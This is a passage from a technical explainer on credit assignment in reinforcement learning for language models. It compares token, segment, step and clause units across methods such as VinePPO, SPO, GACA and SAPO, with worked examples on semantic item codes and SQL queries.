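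For item codes of three tokens, each with 256 options, A^H is about 16.8 million. If the expert gives the best code a probability of at least 1/256, then ξ = 1 and the learner needs at most 256² = 65,536 attempts, which is 256 times fewer than A^H.

The argument assumes token rewards, which an exact-match checker doesn't provide. The comparison also makes learning from total rewards look worse than it is in practice, because it treats each response as unrelated to the others. When a neural network learns something about one code, its predictions for similar codes also change.

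In practice, Zhong and colleagues get token rewards from a second model, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A token's reward depends on how much more probable the token is under this model than under the original one. With an 8-billion-parameter chat model, PPO using these rewards won 27.0% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after a correction for response length, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO. It also matched ordinary PPO's performance with an eighth of the data. So token rewards can help even if nobody labels tokens. However, these rewards were estimated from judgments of whole responses, and the task had no exact right answer.

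### Estimating values from the final verdict

When the only feedback is a final 0 or 1, the traditional source of values is PPO's critic. PPO takes the change in the critic's prediction at each token, δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and adds the later changes with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The last term uses the actual reward instead of a prediction. The lower λ is, the more this sum relies on the critic. Guo and colleagues explain that critics often do badly here because each prompt leads to its own distribution of responses, and the critic may be trained on only eight responses per prompt. This makes it hard to generalize from the value of prefixes in one prompt to their value in another.

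*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2024) replaces the critic with sampling. It splits a mathematical solution into steps at line breaks. The current model generates several new continuations from each break, and the checker grades them. The share that succeed estimates the value at that point, and the difference between two neighbouring estimates is the advantage of the step between them. On two mathematics datasets, VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and matched PPO's accuracy with up to nine times fewer updates, though the extra continuations take compute.

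These estimates are unbiased but noisy. The paper's main experiments used nine continuations per prefix. With nine, the estimated fall from 0.6 to 0.1 in the query example has a standard error of about 0.19, so the fall would usually be clear. The estimated rise from 0.5 to 0.6 after `SELECT name` has a standard error of about 0.23, so the estimate would often have the wrong sign. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 200 continuations per prefix.

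*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid both the critic and the extra samples. It starts by regrouping PPO's sum so that each change δₜ applies to the token at position t and, with weights λ, λ² and so on, to the tokens before it. These weights form a decaying record of earlier actions, called an eligibility trace, which passes credit or blame for the outcome back through the response.

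GRPO-λ keeps the trace, but without a critic it has no δₜ. It uses the rollout's group advantage A at every position instead. Ignoring clipping, the token at position j of a T-token response then gets

A · (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−j))

With λ = 0.99 and 500 tokens, the first token has a weight of about 99 and the last has a weight of 1. The weights depend only on position, so if `country` is the mistake, it gets almost the same blame as the tokens on either side of it.

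The method still beat GRPO by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points across four models, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and several training sets. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 42.9% to 45.1%. But it's doubtful that better credit assignment explains the gain. Parthasarathi and colleagues tried a simpler variant whose weights increase towards the end of the response, and it performed about as well on average. They also limited negative advantages to −0.1 to keep training stable, which greatly softens the penalty for failure and may account for some of the gain. Even with this limit, the model drifted further from its starting point than under GRPO.

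### Weighting tokens by influence

Another approach keeps the rollout's advantage and changes how much of it each token gets. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping*, Li and colleagues mask one token of the reasoning at a time and measure how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. Tokens with little influence get a weight below 1, and influential ones get a higher weight. The method then rescales the weights to average 1, so the total credit stays the same.

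To test whether these scores find decisive tokens, they sampled 500 solutions, replaced individual tokens with the model's second choice and let the model finish. They counted a token as decisive if the final answer changed from right to wrong. Ranking tokens by influence found more of the decisive ones than ranking them by entropy, the model's uncertainty at each position.

This at least partly explains the gain over GRPO reported in the previous section. But boosting influential tokens without reducing the others did even worse than the reverse. Training became unstable, and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark ended 14.5 points below GRPO's.

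Influence also doesn't measure correctness, since masking `SELECT name` might change the final query a great deal even though that text is right. A positive weight changes the size of an advantage but not its sign, so training still lowers the probability of every token in a failed query, including the correct ones.

In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) tested whether the model itself could supply the sign of each token's credit. For 400 mathematical solutions, they recomputed the probability of each token after telling the model that the solution was correct, and again after telling it that the solution was wrong. If the shifts in probability showed which tokens deserved credit, the two messages should have moved each token's probability in opposite directions.

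More than 80% of tokens barely moved under either message. Among those that moved noticeably under both, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. The largest shifts were on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical operators hardly moved. He et al. then used the direction of the shift to set the sign of the advantage for the most sensitive tokens. This reversed the sign for only about 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but training collapsed within about 30 updates, with the model repeating words like "the" and "but".

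They therefore use the shifts only to decide how much credit a token gets. Sensitive tokens get up to 20% less credit before rescaling, and the checker's result still determines whether the credit is positive or negative. On average across five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 53.7% with this method, compared with 49.0% with GRPO, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.3%, compared with 71.2%.

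This is compatible with Li and colleagues giving influential tokens more credit, because they measure how a token affects the answer, while this method measures how sensitive a token is to praise or criticism of the solution. However, giving sensitive tokens slightly *more* credit also beat GRPO, though by less, which makes it hard to conclude that the method works because those tokens deserve less.

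### Why some researchers prefer segments

The difficulty of estimating values is a reason to use units larger than tokens. A 500-token response has 500 changes in value to estimate, most of them close to zero. Dividing it into ten segments reduces that to ten. Each segment's advantage is the sum of the changes inside it, so it's often larger than any single token's. The sampling noise depends on the values at the two ends of the segment and the number of continuations sampled there, and doesn't grow with the segment's length. A segment can therefore have a clearer signal even if no individual estimate is more precise.

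Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), the method of Guo and colleagues, places segment boundaries using cut points, which are tokens to which the model gave a probability below some threshold. The response could easily have gone another way at these tokens, so the value is more likely to change there. SPO gives each segment the same number of cut points, five in the main experiments. In a query, a keyword such as FROM is often nearly certain, so the cut points would tend to fall on the choice of column, table or filter.

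At each boundary, the model writes nine continuations, and the share that are correct estimates the value at that point. The segment's advantage is the value at its end minus the value at its start. SPO applies a probability mask that gives this advantage only to the segment's low-probability tokens, so the nearly certain ones are left out of the policy update.

Guo and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tested the mask separately:

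| Method | Accuracy without the mask | Accuracy with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment values helped in both columns, but adding the mask alone to GRPO closed 7.9 points of its 11-point gap with full SPO. The mask requires neither continuations nor estimates of each segment's contribution. Guo and colleagues suggest that it directs credit towards the tokens most likely to affect the outcome and may reduce overfitting. The size of its effect is still surprising, because the nearly certain tokens it excludes have small gradients anyway. If we compared SPO only with unmasked GRPO, we would attribute much of the mask's effect to the segments.

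Segments with two cut points did slightly better than segments with five, and segments with 100 did much worse. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require going down to single tokens. Dividing the text at cut points also worked better than dividing it at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens, even though it used fewer continuations.

For long reasoning, SPO samples responses in a tree. The model writes six openings of 30 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 30 tokens, and then completes each of those in six ways, giving 216 responses. The value of a branch is the average result of the responses that continue from it, and SPO computes the branch's advantage by comparing it with branches that share the same prefix. SPO also trains on these responses, which VinePPO does not do with its continuations.

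On MATH500, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way scored 73.6% against 62.0% for GRPO when responses were limited to about 2,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the gap shrank to 84.8% against 84.0%. Guo and colleagues think more precise credit taught the model to reach its answers more directly, which would mean the method mainly improved efficiency.

Segments can help a critic as well. In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) keep PPO's critic but use its predictions only at segment boundaries, which they also place at low-probability tokens. Their analysis assumes that the critic's error grows with the distance from the end of the response and that all segments have M tokens. The bias of the advantage at the first token is then at most

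α · exp(T/β) · [ 1 + (1 − λ) / (exp(M/β) − λ) ]

where T is the response length, and α and β describe the size of the critic's error and how it grows with distance. With λ = 0.95 and β = 100, the bracket falls from about 1.83 for single tokens to 1.07 for 50-token segments. The 1 that remains comes from the critic's error at the starting prefix. That error is the same whichever token comes next, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't bias the gradient. The fraction, which comes from errors at later positions, is the harmful part, and longer segments remove most of it.

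In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% on four mathematics benchmarks with segments, compared with 38.9% for the best PPO version without them. GRPO reached 38.1%, but that score comes from an earlier point in the run because its training became unstable.

*MA-RLHF* (Chai and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to learning from human preferences. It groups tokens into "macro actions", an older reinforcement learning term for a series of basic actions that the algorithm treats as one. A macro action can be a fixed number of tokens, a phrase from a grammatical parse, or a stretch of text whose boundaries depend on how predictable the tokens are.

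The main advantage of short segments over single tokens is that they put fewer steps between an action and the final reward. In PPO's sum, the reward has a direct weight of λ⁵⁰⁰ for an action 500 steps earlier. At λ = 0.95 that is practically zero, so almost all of the action's credit has to come from the critic's predictions. Grouping five tokens into one action cuts the distance to 100 steps and raises the weight to about 0.006. That is still small, though almost a billion times larger, and the benefit is much more noticeable for actions near the end.

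Chai and colleagues report gains of up to 30% over token-level training in summarization and code generation, 18% in dialogue and 8% in question answering. Their method matched the performance of token-level training 1.7 to 2 times faster. Most of these tasks used a learned reward model, so the results may not carry over to an exact-match reward. The version based on parsing seems the most promising for structured outputs, because a query's natural phrases are its clauses.

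### Letting the unit vary

SPO's segments vary in length, but the method uses the same kind of estimate for all of them. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) argues that the best unit changes from one decision to the next. Its method, GACA, is for agents that take many steps to complete a task. Each step is a full response containing reasoning and a command, so even GACA's smaller unit is much larger than a token.

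GACA combines two estimates of a step's advantage. The coarse estimate compares the outcome of the whole episode with those of other attempts at the same task, so it mixes in the effects of all the other steps. The fine estimate compares how well agents did after facing the same observation. This is more specific to the step, but it may rest on only a few comparable steps, and agents with the same observation can have different histories.

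If the fine estimate has weight w, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error is

w = (M_E − χ) / (M_E + M_S − 2χ)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. M_E and M_S are the mean squared errors of the episode-level and step-level estimates, and χ measures how far their errors move together. For example, if the errors are independent, with M_E = 0.4 and M_S = 0.1, the best weight is 0.8. The combined error is then 0.08, which is lower than either estimate achieves alone. At a step with few others to compare with, M_S might be 0.4 and M_E 0.1, and the best weight would be 0.2. No fixed weight is right for both steps.

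The algorithm can't observe these errors, so it instead gives each step a surprise score, based on how improbable the response was per token, and compares it with the episode's average. The fine estimate gets a weight of 0.75 at a step with an average score and 1 at a step with at least twice the average. The reasoning is that an uncertain model is more likely to be choosing between actions with different consequences, so specific credit is more useful. In a check on 64 situations, two fresh samples gave different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising step of each pair, compared with 10.4% at the less surprising step.

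The paper tested the weighting on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Weight of the fine estimate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (episode only) | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% |
| 0.75 | 92.4% |
| 1 (step only) | 84.6% |
| Adaptive | 96.9% |
| Adaptive weights, shuffled between steps | 88.5% |

Combining the two units brought most of the improvement, and neither worked as well alone. Adapting the weight added 3.8 points over the best fixed weight tested. Randomly shuffling each episode's weights across its steps did worse than a constant weight of 0.75, which is good evidence that the placement of the weights matters.

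The size of the adaptive gain is less certain. On 128 test tasks, 3.8 points is about five tasks. The main result comes from one training run, and the reported spread covers only repeated evaluations of the same trained model. That result also uses the checkpoint with the best validation score, although the final one was almost as good at 96.1%. The experiments did not vary the unit within a single answer, so applying the idea to the clauses of a query would go beyond what was tested.

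### A token has no correct answer

The strongest objection to this approach is that an arbitrary token has no correctness label, so its credit is always an estimate. In the example, the rescued query contains `country` and still returns the right customers, even though the token looks like a mistake. Whether the token does any harm depends on what the model is likely to write next. If training teaches the model to add the city filter reliably, the value after `country` might rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and the same token would go from a serious mistake to a good choice. A label or estimate made at the start of training would then be wrong.

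Supporters can reply that the policy gradient needs only the change in value under the current model, not a label, and that sampled continuations estimate this change without bias. This is a good answer for VinePPO and SPO, but less so for lower-compute signals that come from the model's own probabilities. The experiment by He and colleagues shows how badly these signals can fail to distinguish right from wrong.

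Such signals can also depend on how the model is trained. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) examines LoRA, a common technique that saves memory by training small additions to a model while leaving its original parameters fixed. The trained model stays close to the original, so their token probabilities differ little at almost every position. After rescaling, token weights based on this difference can become nearly equal, which amounts to broadcasting again, or concentrate on a few tokens that have little to do with the task. Token weights based on uncertainty mostly reflect where the original model was uncertain rather than what training has changed.

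Sampled continuations have a different weakness under exact match, because they can show that a prefix is useful only if some of them succeed. If a prefix leads to a correct answer 1% of the time, nine continuations will all fail in about 91% of cases, giving the prefix an estimated value of 0, the same as a hopeless one. On hard prompts, the value of a correct token can therefore be estimated at 0 because the model can't yet reliably finish the answer.

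## The case for units the checker can verify, shown on item codes

A checker can verify an item code token by token. If the customer's next item has the code 12-200-7, the checker can compare each of the model's three tokens with the reference, and no continuation can make a wrong first token right. The token `country` in a half-written query can't be checked this way, because later text may still make it right. Item codes therefore suggest another choice of action unit, in which each part that the checker can verify gets its own advantage.

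### How an item gets its code

Older recommender systems give each item an arbitrary number, such as film 4200. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *IDs That Mean Something* that these numbers carry no information about the items. What the system learns about one film therefore doesn't transfer to a similar one, and it has to learn about each new film from scratch.

A semantic ID puts some of the item's content into its name. Many systems build it by residual quantization, which He, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation*:

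1. A text encoder turns the item's title, category and description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
2. The system compares the embedding with a codebook, a learned list of (typically) 256 vectors, and picks the nearest one. The position of that vector in the list is the first token.
3. It subtracts the vector from the embedding and approximates the remainder with a second codebook, which gives the second token.
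4. It subtracts again and uses a third codebook for the third token.

Suppose an embedding were the single number 6.3. A first codebook containing 0, 5 and 10 would give 5 and leave 1.3. A second containing −1, 0 and 1 would give 1 and leave 0.3 for the third. So early tokens set the rough position, and later ones correct it. In one catalogue of office products, packs of black, blue and red BIC pens have the codes 255-117-30, 255-117-124 and 255-117-102.

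*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023) introduced TIGER, a recommender that reads the codes of a customer's past items in order and generates the code of the next one. To prevent the model from generating codes that match no item, developers often store all valid codes in a prefix tree and allow only tokens that continue one of them. Google, Kuaishou and Meta have also used semantic IDs as inputs to conventional ranking models.

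A partly correct code is only a rough sign of a similar item. In *Understanding Semantic IDs*, Wang and Li (2026) tested eight ways of building codes on three Amazon categories. On average, an item's neighbours by code included only 32.2% of its ten nearest neighbours by embedding. Rewording an item's description changed 38.4% of the codes, although the encoder matched the new description to the right item in 99.57% of cases.

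### A unit between the rollout and the token

SAPO trains a model that writes three blocks of reasoning and then the three tokens of an item code. Zheng and colleagues argue that the whole rollout is too coarse a unit, because a single verdict on it doesn't show which of the three code tokens was wrong. They also argue that a single token is too fine, because a word in the reasoning has no correct answer to compare it with.

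They choose a unit in between, which they call a reasoning step. The first step is the first block of reasoning plus the first code token, and the second and third steps follow the same pattern. Each step contains exactly one token that the checker can verify. The pairing only determines how to divide credit. Every code token can depend on all three blocks, because the model finishes all its reasoning before it starts the code.

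Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) had made this argument earlier in *Rank-GRPO*, a paper that shares two authors with SAPO. They trained a model to write ranked lists of films and treated each film as one action. They objected that a single score for the whole list gives a poor film near the end credit for good ones at the top. In *Rank-GRPO*, a film's return can also include its effect on the films after it, whereas SAPO credits a step only for its own code token.

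### From three checks to an update

The reward for step k of rollout i is 1 if its code token equals the reference token and 0 otherwise. The last step earns another 0.2 if the response has exactly three blocks of reasoning and a valid code. SAPO then compares each step with the same step in the other rollouts of the group:

Aᵢₖ = (rᵢₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

Next it divides the advantage by Lᵢₖ, the number of tokens in the step, including the code token:

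Ãᵢₖ = Aᵢₖ / Lᵢₖ

The objective applies this value to every token t in the step, with the usual clipped token ratio ρ:

J = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Ãᵢₖ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Ãᵢₖ ) ]

Here N is the total number of tokens in the group. Like its GRPO baseline, SAPO also subtracts a small penalty for drifting from the initial model.

Take the earlier group of eight, in which one rollout writes the target 12-200-7, three write near misses that begin with 12-200, and four get the first token wrong. Assume that those four match none of the tokens and that every response has the right format. Before the division by length, the advantages are:

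| Rollouts | GRPO, every token | SAPO, step 1 | SAPO, step 2 | SAPO, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (1) | +2.65 | +1 | +1 | +2.65 |
| Near misses (3) | −0.38 | +1 | +1 | −0.38 |
| Wrong first token (4) | −0.38 | −1 | −1 | −0.38 |

GRPO pushes down the near misses' correct tokens 12 and 200, while SAPO pushes them up. This difference matters more when each rollout has its own reasoning, because the opposing pushes on shared correct tokens no longer cancel. If the rollout that matched the target had been a fourth near miss, GRPO would have had no reward differences to compare, but SAPO's first two columns would have stayed the same.

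Dividing by length gives every step the same total weight for a given advantage. Without it, a 200-token step would get four times the total weight of a 50-token step. It also means that each token in a longer failure gets a smaller penalty, as with GRPO's own division by length.

SAPO checks each position regardless of whether the earlier ones are right, so it rewards the third token of the code 90-4-7 even though that code names an unrelated item. If it's the only one of 16 rollouts to end in 7, that token gets an advantage of √15 ≈ +3.87, which makes the unrelated item more likely. Such accidental matches should be rare with 256 tokens to choose from. The format bonus can have a similarly large effect. If all 16 rollouts miss the third token and one is malformed, the malformed one gets an advantage of −3.87, although its reward is only 0.2 lower than the others'.

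*OneSearch-V2*, a system for product search at Kuaishou, avoids rewarding accidental matches. It appeared in March 2026, two months before SAPO, and gave each position of a five-token code its own group advantage. It also multiplies the update for each later token by a gate that depends on how much of the preceding code is right. If none of the preceding code is right, the gate is 0 and the later token gets no update.

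### Why separate checks carry more signal

Exact match does contain information about each part, but other parts can hide it. Let Xₖ be 1 if part k is right and 0 otherwise, and let pₖ be the chance that it's right. Y is 1 if the whole answer is right, which happens with probability P. Since Y can be 1 only when Xₖ is 1, the average of Xₖ·Y is simply P. The covariance of the two is therefore

P − pₖP = P(1 − pₖ)

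The variances are pₖ(1 − pₖ) and P(1 − P). Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives the correlation between getting part k right and getting an exact match:

corr(Xₖ, Y) = √( P(1 − pₖ) / (pₖ(1 − P)) )

If the parts are independent, P is the product of their chances of being correct. With three parts at 0.5 each, P is 0.125 and the final check's correlation with Xₖ is about 0.38. With ten such parts, P is about 0.001 and the correlation falls to 0.03. A separate check of part k has a correlation of 1 with Xₖ, however many parts there are.

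With three such parts, the calculated average GRPO advantage is +0.38 for rollouts that get the first part right and −0.38 for those that get it wrong. With ten parts, the averages are +0.03 and −0.03. Computing a separate advantage for the first part gives +1 and −1 with either number of parts.

The sign is correct throughout, so GRPO can still learn from the verdict on the whole answer, but it needs many more samples. As a rough rule, a correlation r becomes distinguishable from chance after about 4/r² observations, or 28 rollouts for three parts and about 4,100 for ten.

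*Option-GRPO* (2026), a method for writing code with unfamiliar software libraries, derives a related gain from crediting only the decisions that affect the reward. If there are K such decisions among T tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor on the order of √(T/K), or about ten for three decisions among 300 tokens. SAPO doesn't get this gain, because it spreads each step's credit over all the reasoning in that step.

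Separate checks also make uniform groups, in which every sample gets the same score, less common. If an answer has three independent parts, each right 30% of the time, the whole answer is right 2.7% of the time. Only about 20% of groups of eight answers then contain both right and wrong answers, but 94% contain both right and wrong versions of any given part.

Item codes don't fit the independence assumption well. *Where Reasoning Matters*, a 2026 paper on semantic IDs, distinguishes parallel codes from hierarchical ones, which include codes built by residual quantization. In a parallel code, each token describes a separate portion of the embedding. In a hierarchical code, each token refines the ones before it, so a model that gets the first token wrong will rarely match the others. At the extreme, a later token matches only when everything before it does:

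| Share of groups of eight that are mixed | Whole code | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens independent, each right 30% of the time | 20% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Each token right 30% of the time after a correct prefix, otherwise never | 20% | 94% | 53% | 20% |

In the second row, a separate check on the third token is no more informative than exact match, since the two always agree. The additional signal comes from the first two tokens. Real semantic IDs are probably closer to this row, whereas the date and province in a record may be closer to independent. (The correlation formula holds in either case, because independence only matters for calculating P.)

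Even so, there is plenty of room for more signal. In *From Interests to Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Di and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same three Amazon categories as SAPO, using groups of 16 rollouts. In 69% to 81% of groups, depending on the category and the stage of training, every rollout received the same exact-match reward.

### Results on three Amazon categories

Zheng and colleagues tested SAPO on Amazon reviews of office products (3,459 items), video games (3,858) and industrial and scientific goods (3,686), using the last item in each customer's sequence as the test. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they taught it the item codes and the three-block reasoning format, and all their reinforcement learning variants started from that checkpoint.

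Recall@5 is the share of customers whose actual next item appears in the model's top five, and Recall@10 uses the top ten. NDCG@10 also scores the item by its position in the list, with 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth.

There were eleven baselines. Three were traditional sequence models, four generated item codes without reasoning, and four used reasoning. The closest comparison is SIDReasoner, the system that He and colleagues built. It also writes reasoning before a three-token code, but its reward depends on m, the number of leading tokens that are right:

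R = 1 / 2^(3 − m)

A code with two correct leading tokens scores 0.5, and one with a wrong first token scores 0.125. SIDReasoner adds a small reward for a valid code and applies the resulting advantage to the whole rollout, so it gives partial credit without dividing that credit between steps.

| Category and measure | Best baseline without reasoning | SIDReasoner, tested by Zheng and colleagues | SIDReasoner, its own paper | SAPO |
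|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, Recall@5 | 0.1315 | 0.1381 | 0.1373 | 0.1362 |
| Office, Recall@10 | 0.1520 | 0.1629 | 0.1648 | 0.1643 |
| Office, NDCG@10 | 0.1139 | 0.1197 | 0.1208 | 0.1245 |
| Games, Recall@5 | 0.0539 | 0.0578 | 0.0710 | 0.0620 |
| Games, Recall@10 | 0.0746 | 0.0897 | 0.1031 | 0.0986 |
| Games, NDCG@10 | 0.0462 | 0.0487 | 0.0563 | 0.0529 |
| Industrial, Recall@5 | 0.1080 | 0.1109 | 0.1109 | 0.1176 |
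| Industrial, Recall@10 | 0.1389 | 0.1438 | 0.1438 | 0.1416 |
| Industrial, NDCG@10 | 0.0950 | 0.1010 | 0.1010 | 0.1012 |

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, SAPO beats SIDReasoner on ten of twelve measures (the table leaves out NDCG@5). SIDReasoner does better on the other two, Recall@5 for office products and Recall@10 for industrial goods. Another reasoning system, R²ec, has the best Recall@5 on games, at 0.0655. SAPO has the best NDCG in every category, so its main strength is placing the right item higher in the list.

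But this lead depends on which SIDReasoner results we use. Zheng and colleagues tested the model files SIDReasoner's developers released, and on games they measured much lower scores than the developers had published for a test set of the same size. SAPO beats the published scores on only five of twelve measures, and on none for games. The table therefore doesn't establish that dividing credit by step beats broadcasting a graded reward.

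SAPO's advantage is clearer in the training curves, but these compare it with exact-match GRPO, a weaker baseline than SIDReasoner. On industrial goods, GRPO's reward was noisier than SAPO's, its responses changed more in length, and it drifted further from the starting model. On games, its reward collapsed or oscillated and the drift grew quickly. The difference was smaller on office products.

Some of GRPO's responses on games had also become malformed. For a customer whose history included *Super Mario World* and *Super Mario 64*, it wrote the same paragraph twice, confused a console with a PlayStation 2, and then recommended a case for game cards. SAPO recommended the correct item, *Yoshi's Story*, whose code shares its first token with the codes of both Mario games. But SAPO also made mistakes. For a customer who had bought highlighters twice, it recommended more highlighters, while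 GRPO correctly predicted file folders.

### What the gain comes from

SAPO changes three things at once: the reward, the advantage and the division by length. Zheng and colleagues retrained the model with some of these removed. Their results for Recall@5 were:

| Version | Office | Games | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.1143 | 0.0577 | 0.1032 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.1235 | 0.0290 | 0.1032 |
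| Exact-match reward shared by all steps, divided by length | 0.1268 | 0.0591 | 0.1149 |
| Reward for each token, but one advantage per rollout, divided by length | 0.1229 | 0.0625 | 0.1171 |
| Full SAPO | 0.1362 | 0.0620 | 0.1176 |

On games, plain GRPO halved the model's Recall@5 from its level before reinforcement learning, so most of SAPO's apparent gain over GRPO in that category comes from avoiding this drop. Full SAPO raised Recall@5 from 0.0577 at the starting checkpoint to 0.0620.

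The version in the third row checks only whether the whole code is right and gives every step the same advantage, so its training signal has no information about which token failed. It differs from plain GRPO mainly in dividing the advantage by the length of each step. Yet it closes 91% of the gap between GRPO and full SAPO on games and 81% on industrial goods, though only 26% on office products. For NDCG@10, the figures are 89%, 80% and 20%.

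In two of the three categories, then, most of the advantage over GRPO may not come from better credit assignment. The appendix doesn't rule this out, because it gives the same clipping range for SAPO and the outcome-reward baselines and describes no run that keeps separate credit for each step but drops the division by length. The format bonus may also contribute. The run in the third row is described as removing only the reward for matching tokens, which suggests that it kept the bonus, while the description of plain GRPO doesn't mention one.

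The division could plausibly stabilize training by changing the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If a step has 100 tokens, the division makes the reward term 100 times smaller for each token. Shrinking everything equally would change little, because the optimizer, AdamW, adapts its step size to the typical size of the gradient. But as the objective is written, the penalty doesn't shrink, so it becomes about 100 times stronger relative to the reward, which would by itself limit the drift that GRPO showed.

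But exact-match GRPO doesn't have to collapse on this task. When Zhu and colleagues trained it on games with the same base model and number of rollouts, its Recall@5 fell only slightly, from 0.0591 to 0.0583. They used no drift penalty, because one had made no material difference on games. They also used a lower learning rate than SAPO (7 × 10⁻⁷ rather than 1 × 10⁻⁶) and an additional clipping rule that limits updates from negative advantages. GRPO's failure on games in the SAPO paper may therefore reflect its training settings as much as its action unit.

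The fourth row tests separate advantages more directly. It keeps the reward for each correct token and the division by length, but combines the rewards into one advantage for the rollout. This version is better than full SAPO by about three customers out of 6,142 on games and worse by about two out of 4,533 on industrial goods. On office products it scores 0.0133 lower, or about 65 customers out of 4,866.

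So the case for giving each step its own advantage rests mostly on office products. There, adding either the reward for each token or separate credit alone hardly improves on GRPO, but adding both gains 0.0127. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each needs the other, which may be right. But they report no repeated training seeds, so the full version may have had a lucky run.

Zhu and colleagues trained their version of GRPO, which also rewards correctly formatted reasoning, with three seeds. The standard deviation across seeds reached 0.0053 on at least one measure. A difference of 0.0005 between single runs is far too small to interpret. A difference of 0.0133 is probably real, but it could be considerably smaller or larger if the runs were repeated.

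### Other tests of finer credit on codes

Zhu and colleagues also tested a graded reward without separate credit. They added SIDReasoner's reward for correct leading tokens to exact match and broadcast the result. The table shows how much Recall@10 improved over each paper's own starting checkpoint:

| Method | Office | Games | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded reward, broadcast (Zhu and colleagues) | +0.0081 | +0.0138 | +0.0128 |
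| SAPO (Zheng and colleagues) | +0.0233 | +0.0060 | +0.0117 |

The starting checkpoints and training settings differ, so small gaps mean little. But the result agrees with SAPO's own ablation. On games and industrial goods, rewarding the model for how much of its code was right worked about as well as rewarding each step separately, or better. On office products, SAPO gained more. The published statistics don't clearly explain this exception. The office catalogue uses 88 different first tokens, compared with 60 for games and 48 for industrial goods, so its first choice may be somewhat harder, but this is only a guess.

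OneSearch-V2 tests this at a larger scale, using three months of search data from Kuaishou. The product that a customer ordered appeared in the top ten for 22.48% of orders with plain GRPO, and for 22.65% with an advantage for each position and the prefix gate. The mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the right product is nearer the top, rose from 0.1106 to 0.1136. The gains are small and come from changing the reward and the clipping as well as the action unit.

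Document search has a similar structure, because a model can retrieve a document by writing its identifier. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards for whole identifiers with rewards for each token, using GRPO for both. The token reward measures how closely the model's internal state at each position resembles that of a fixed reference model writing the correct identifier, so it isn't an exact check. Every token also receives a bonus if the whole identifier is right.

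On MS MARCO, a benchmark of web searches, the right document came first for 39.6% of queries with token rewards and 39.1% with whole-identifier rewards. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions answered from Wikipedia, the figures were 50.0% and 48.8%. The model had started at 42.3% on Natural Questions, so most of the improvement there came from reinforcement learning itself. The Natural Questions identifiers were short sequences of code tokens, as in SAPO, while the MS MARCO identifiers were titles and web addresses. Token rewards helped more with codes, which fits the idea that crediting each token separately works best when each token is a real choice, although the two benchmarks also differ in their documents and queries.

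## Database queries and proofs: clauses and steps as units

The clauses of a database query are harder to check than the tokens of an item code. A database can run a whole query but not a WHERE clause on its own, and whether the clause is right can depend on the rest of the query. Several groups have built training methods around clauses anyway, because a clause usually expresses one decision, such as which rows to keep.

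### One wrong comparison

Suppose a user asks for the names of customers in Lyon with at least two orders, and the model writes:

`SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Lyon' AND orders > 2`

The only error is in the WHERE clause, which leaves out customers with exactly two orders. If the four customers in Lyon have 1, 2, 3 and 5 orders, this query returns two names instead of the correct three.

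The fix could be either `orders >= 2` or `orders > 1`. The table shows which way each kind of credit would push the text, assuming that some other rollouts in the group succeed:

| Text | Whole query | Clause | Token, compared with `orders >= 2` | Token, compared with `orders > 1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name` | Down | Up | Up | Up |
| `FROM customers` | Down | Up | Up | Up |
| `WHERE city = 'Lyon' AND orders` | Down | Down | Up | Up |
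| `>` | Down | Down | Down | Up |
| `2` | Down | Down | Up | Down |

Whole-query credit lowers the probability of every token in the query. Clause credit doesn't penalize the two correct clauses, but it still penalizes the correct city condition in the WHERE clause. Token credit is more precise, but the token it penalizes depends on which correct query is used as the reference. The WHERE clause is wrong under either reference, which is the main argument for using the clause as the unit.

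### Finding the faulty clause by running the query

Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-SQL*, locate the faulty clause by running the query in pieces. SQL has a fixed logical order of execution, which differs from the order of the text: FROM and JOIN, WHERE, GROUP BY, HAVING, SELECT, ORDER BY, LIMIT. When a query runs but returns the wrong result, the method does the following:

1. It compares the result with the reference result and classifies the difference as one of ten types, such as missing rows, extra rows or a wrong number of columns.
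2. It runs the FROM clause alone, keeping all columns, and then adds the other clauses one at a time in logical order.
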